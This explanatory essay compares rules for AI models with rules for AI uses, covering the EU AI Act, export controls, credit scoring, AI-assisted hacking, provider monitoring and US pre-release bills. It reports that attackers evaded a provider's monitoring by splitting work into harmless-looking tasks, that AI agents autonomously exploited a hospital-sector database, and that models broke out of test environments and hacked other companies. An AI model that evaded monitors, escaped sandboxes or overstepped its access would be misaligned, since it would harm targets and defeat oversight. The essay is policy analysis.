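The repealed American entry for model weights, 4E091, started at 10^26 operations. Alder, the invented model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, fell below that threshold but would be well above the European one. Exceeding the threshold has smaller consequences in Europe, because the developer takes on duties but does not need permission to release the model. The European threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Compute is a weak measure of capability, but that is a less serious problem here than it was for 4E091.

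### Why legislators added rules for models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, classified each AI system by its intended purpose. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the law, and people were soon using one model to write code, essays and legal letters.

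Under a law based only on uses, a small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have been responsible for the tool, although only the model's developer knew how the model had been trained. Some dangers, such as a model helping amateurs make weapons or break into computers, also fell under no listed use, because nobody sells a product with that declared purpose.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in November 2023. They argued that the risk lay in applications rather than in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The agreement reached in December kept the binding duties.

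Legislators have since postponed much of the older layer. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The National Law Review gives the new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
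| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also adds banned categories and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

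The delay happened because companies needed technical standards and guidelines that were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Independent experts had written a code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, but it was for a small number of developers with similar products, while the high-risk rules have to work for banks, schools, employers and toymakers. Regulating uses leaves most of the technology unregulated, but it means that many more organisations have to understand the rules.

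### An American control on satellite-image software

The United States tried a much narrower approach in January 2020, when it put one AI application on its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed the software in 0Y521, the holding category that Mayer Brown later suggested for AI models. The bureau thought the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

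The entry covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that recognises patterns in images, to analyse satellite and similar imagery. The program also had to have four features:

- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle;
- a function that evens out differences in the examples' size, colour and rotation;
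- a function that trains the network on the examples; and
- a function that uses the trained network to find the same object in new images.

The entry would not have covered a program that did all this from typed commands, without a graphical interface. It also would not have covered an ordinary image-recognition library, because nobody had designed it specially for satellite pictures. The entry controlled a component, but its definition of that component included one use. That kept the burden on other software companies small and made the control easy to avoid.

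Controls in this category last a year unless the government extends them. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) describes the first extension, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced a second, which brought the total to three years. The United States proposed a matching control to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement in the first year, but was still relying on the temporary control in the third.

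Any further extension required a senior official to decide that it was in the national interest and publish the decision. No official seems to have done so, and the control probably lapsed in January 2023. General-purpose models that accept images can now do some of the same work, and the entry would not have covered them either.

### The argument for regulating uses

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that testing a model in isolation cannot settle whether it is safe, because harm depends on context. A fraudulent email may contain the same words as an honest one from a bank. The danger comes from the link it carries and the person who sent it, and the model that wrote the text has no information about either. They conclude that defences often belong where the attack arrives, for example in the email filter.

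Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is more concerned about research and the concentration of power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) he compares general-purpose models to computers and pens, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He argues that if the law demanded such a guarantee, only a few large companies could keep developing models, and only they would have the most capable ones. He would regulate the use of models but not their development.

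In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer also wanted European law to concentrate on high-risk applications. They thought a developer could not realistically assess every possible use of a model. But they proposed some minimum duties for all large generative models, so their position is closer to the final AI Act than to Howard's.

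Supporters of use-based rules also point out that much of the law is already in place. Fraud, for example, is illegal with or without AI. Four American agencies said in a joint statement in April 2023 that their existing powers over discrimination, consumer protection and competition applied to automated systems.

These are good arguments, but they are much weaker where the authorities cannot find the user or a court cannot repair the harm.

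### A bank's credit model

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications and approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 420 of 1,000 from another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts. An inspector can find the difference in the bank's records without knowing who made the model or how it works. The regulator can order the bank to explain the gap or stop using the model, and the bank can reconsider the people it rejected.

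US law has barred lenders from discriminating since the 1970s, and lenders generally have to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision under data-protection law if lenders rely heavily on the score. Applicants therefore have some protection despite the delay to the AI Act. From December 2027 the Act will add duties that apply before any harm occurs, including an assessment of how the model may affect people's fundamental rights.

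A rule about models would add little when a bank uses AI to assess credit applicants. Many credit models are small enough to train on a laptop, so no compute threshold would cover them, and a more powerful model would not necessarily treat applicants less fairly. The bank also has strong reasons to comply with rules on how it uses AI, since it can't easily move its customers abroad or operate under a false name.

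The bank may have bought the model from a supplier that will not explain it, which would make the model harder to correct. The AI Act addresses this by also giving the supplier duties and by requiring developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them.

### An attacker whom nobody can identify

Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, rents a computer under a false name and uses the model to hack into a hospital's network. A law against hacking already exists almost everywhere, so the difficulty is finding the person to apply it to. The developer can't see how the model is used after the download, and the hospital may not notice the intrusion for weeks.

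Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks of this general kind in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out a series of hacking steps. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised security tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers of hosted models.

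Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek's were good enough for many attackers, and that their safeguards were easy to overcome.

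CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. The NCSC has less reason to exaggerate, and its account is calmer. None of the weaknesses was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect. That may also make these attacks look more common relative to quieter ones. Neither account gives the share of attacks that used open models rather than resold access.

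A ban on publishing similar models would not remove the copies attackers already have. Controlling the frameworks looks no easier. The NCSC said Artex was receiving the most attention, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But the NCSC also listed five other frameworks and noted that such tools come and go.

The hospital, however, is as easy to identify as the bank. A government can require it to repair known flaws, limit what each account can reach and watch its network, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. These measures work well against the familiar weaknesses the NCSC describes. They would work much less well if attackers had a model that found new flaws faster than hospitals could repair them.

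### What providers can do about misuse

An attacker who uses a hosted model has to send every request through the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor it. In the best-known public example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers had posed as security testers and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts and warned the targets, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

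Finding such users is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are part of an attack. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the provider would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The provider can reduce the work by looking for accounts that set off many flags over several days, but an attacker can respond by spreading their activity over many accounts.

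Identity checks are meant to make that harder. They work less well when people resell access, because the provider checks the person who opened the account and not the person who uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. It also said that one reseller's network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing this traffic with ordinary requests. The three companies wanted training data rather than help with hacking, but a hacker can buy access the same way.

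Trusted-access programmes avoid part of the problem by starting with few users. The provider offers a dangerous ability only to people it has vetted. OpenAI began such a programme for security work in February 2026, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. As with customer screening in gene synthesis, the provider has to trust much of what the customer says about its plans, but with a hosted model it can keep monitoring use after granting access. These programmes disadvantage independent researchers and small companies, which may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

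Providers have published little evidence of how many attacks these measures prevent. The NCSC's account is consistent with attackers moving to open models because the leading providers block them, but attackers may just prefer cheaper models. Either way, a provider's checks matter most for attacks that need an ability no open model has yet.

### Approval before release

A government can also step in before a model has any users, by requiring the developer to show that the model is safe enough to release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills of this general kind that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by then.

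| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Before a release | The government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | The model has to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
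| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A rule that applied only from release, or only to customers' uses, would not have covered those incidents. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how quickly a company's models become more capable.

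Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. By then, any fixed threshold could be out of date. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At the rate of progress assumed in the example for 4E091, a developer could match a model at that threshold after 18 months with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth as many.

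An earlier Senate draft, from September, would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state rules too, according to BillTrack50. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

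The Trump administration already reviews new frontier models under a voluntary arrangement, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this arrangement into law. After the June directive to Anthropic, developers have good reason to volunteer. But outsiders can't easily judge the review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, which reportedly exempted American companies' open-weight models.

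That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because a review might slow American developers while their Chinese competitors kept publishing.

Like a control on publishing weights, approval lets officials deal with a few known companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital and an attacker, and a test before release measures only its ability to find them. Officials could partly address this by approving how a model is released as well as the model itself. For example, they might allow vetted security teams hosted access but forbid publishing the weights until software makers had fixed the flaws.
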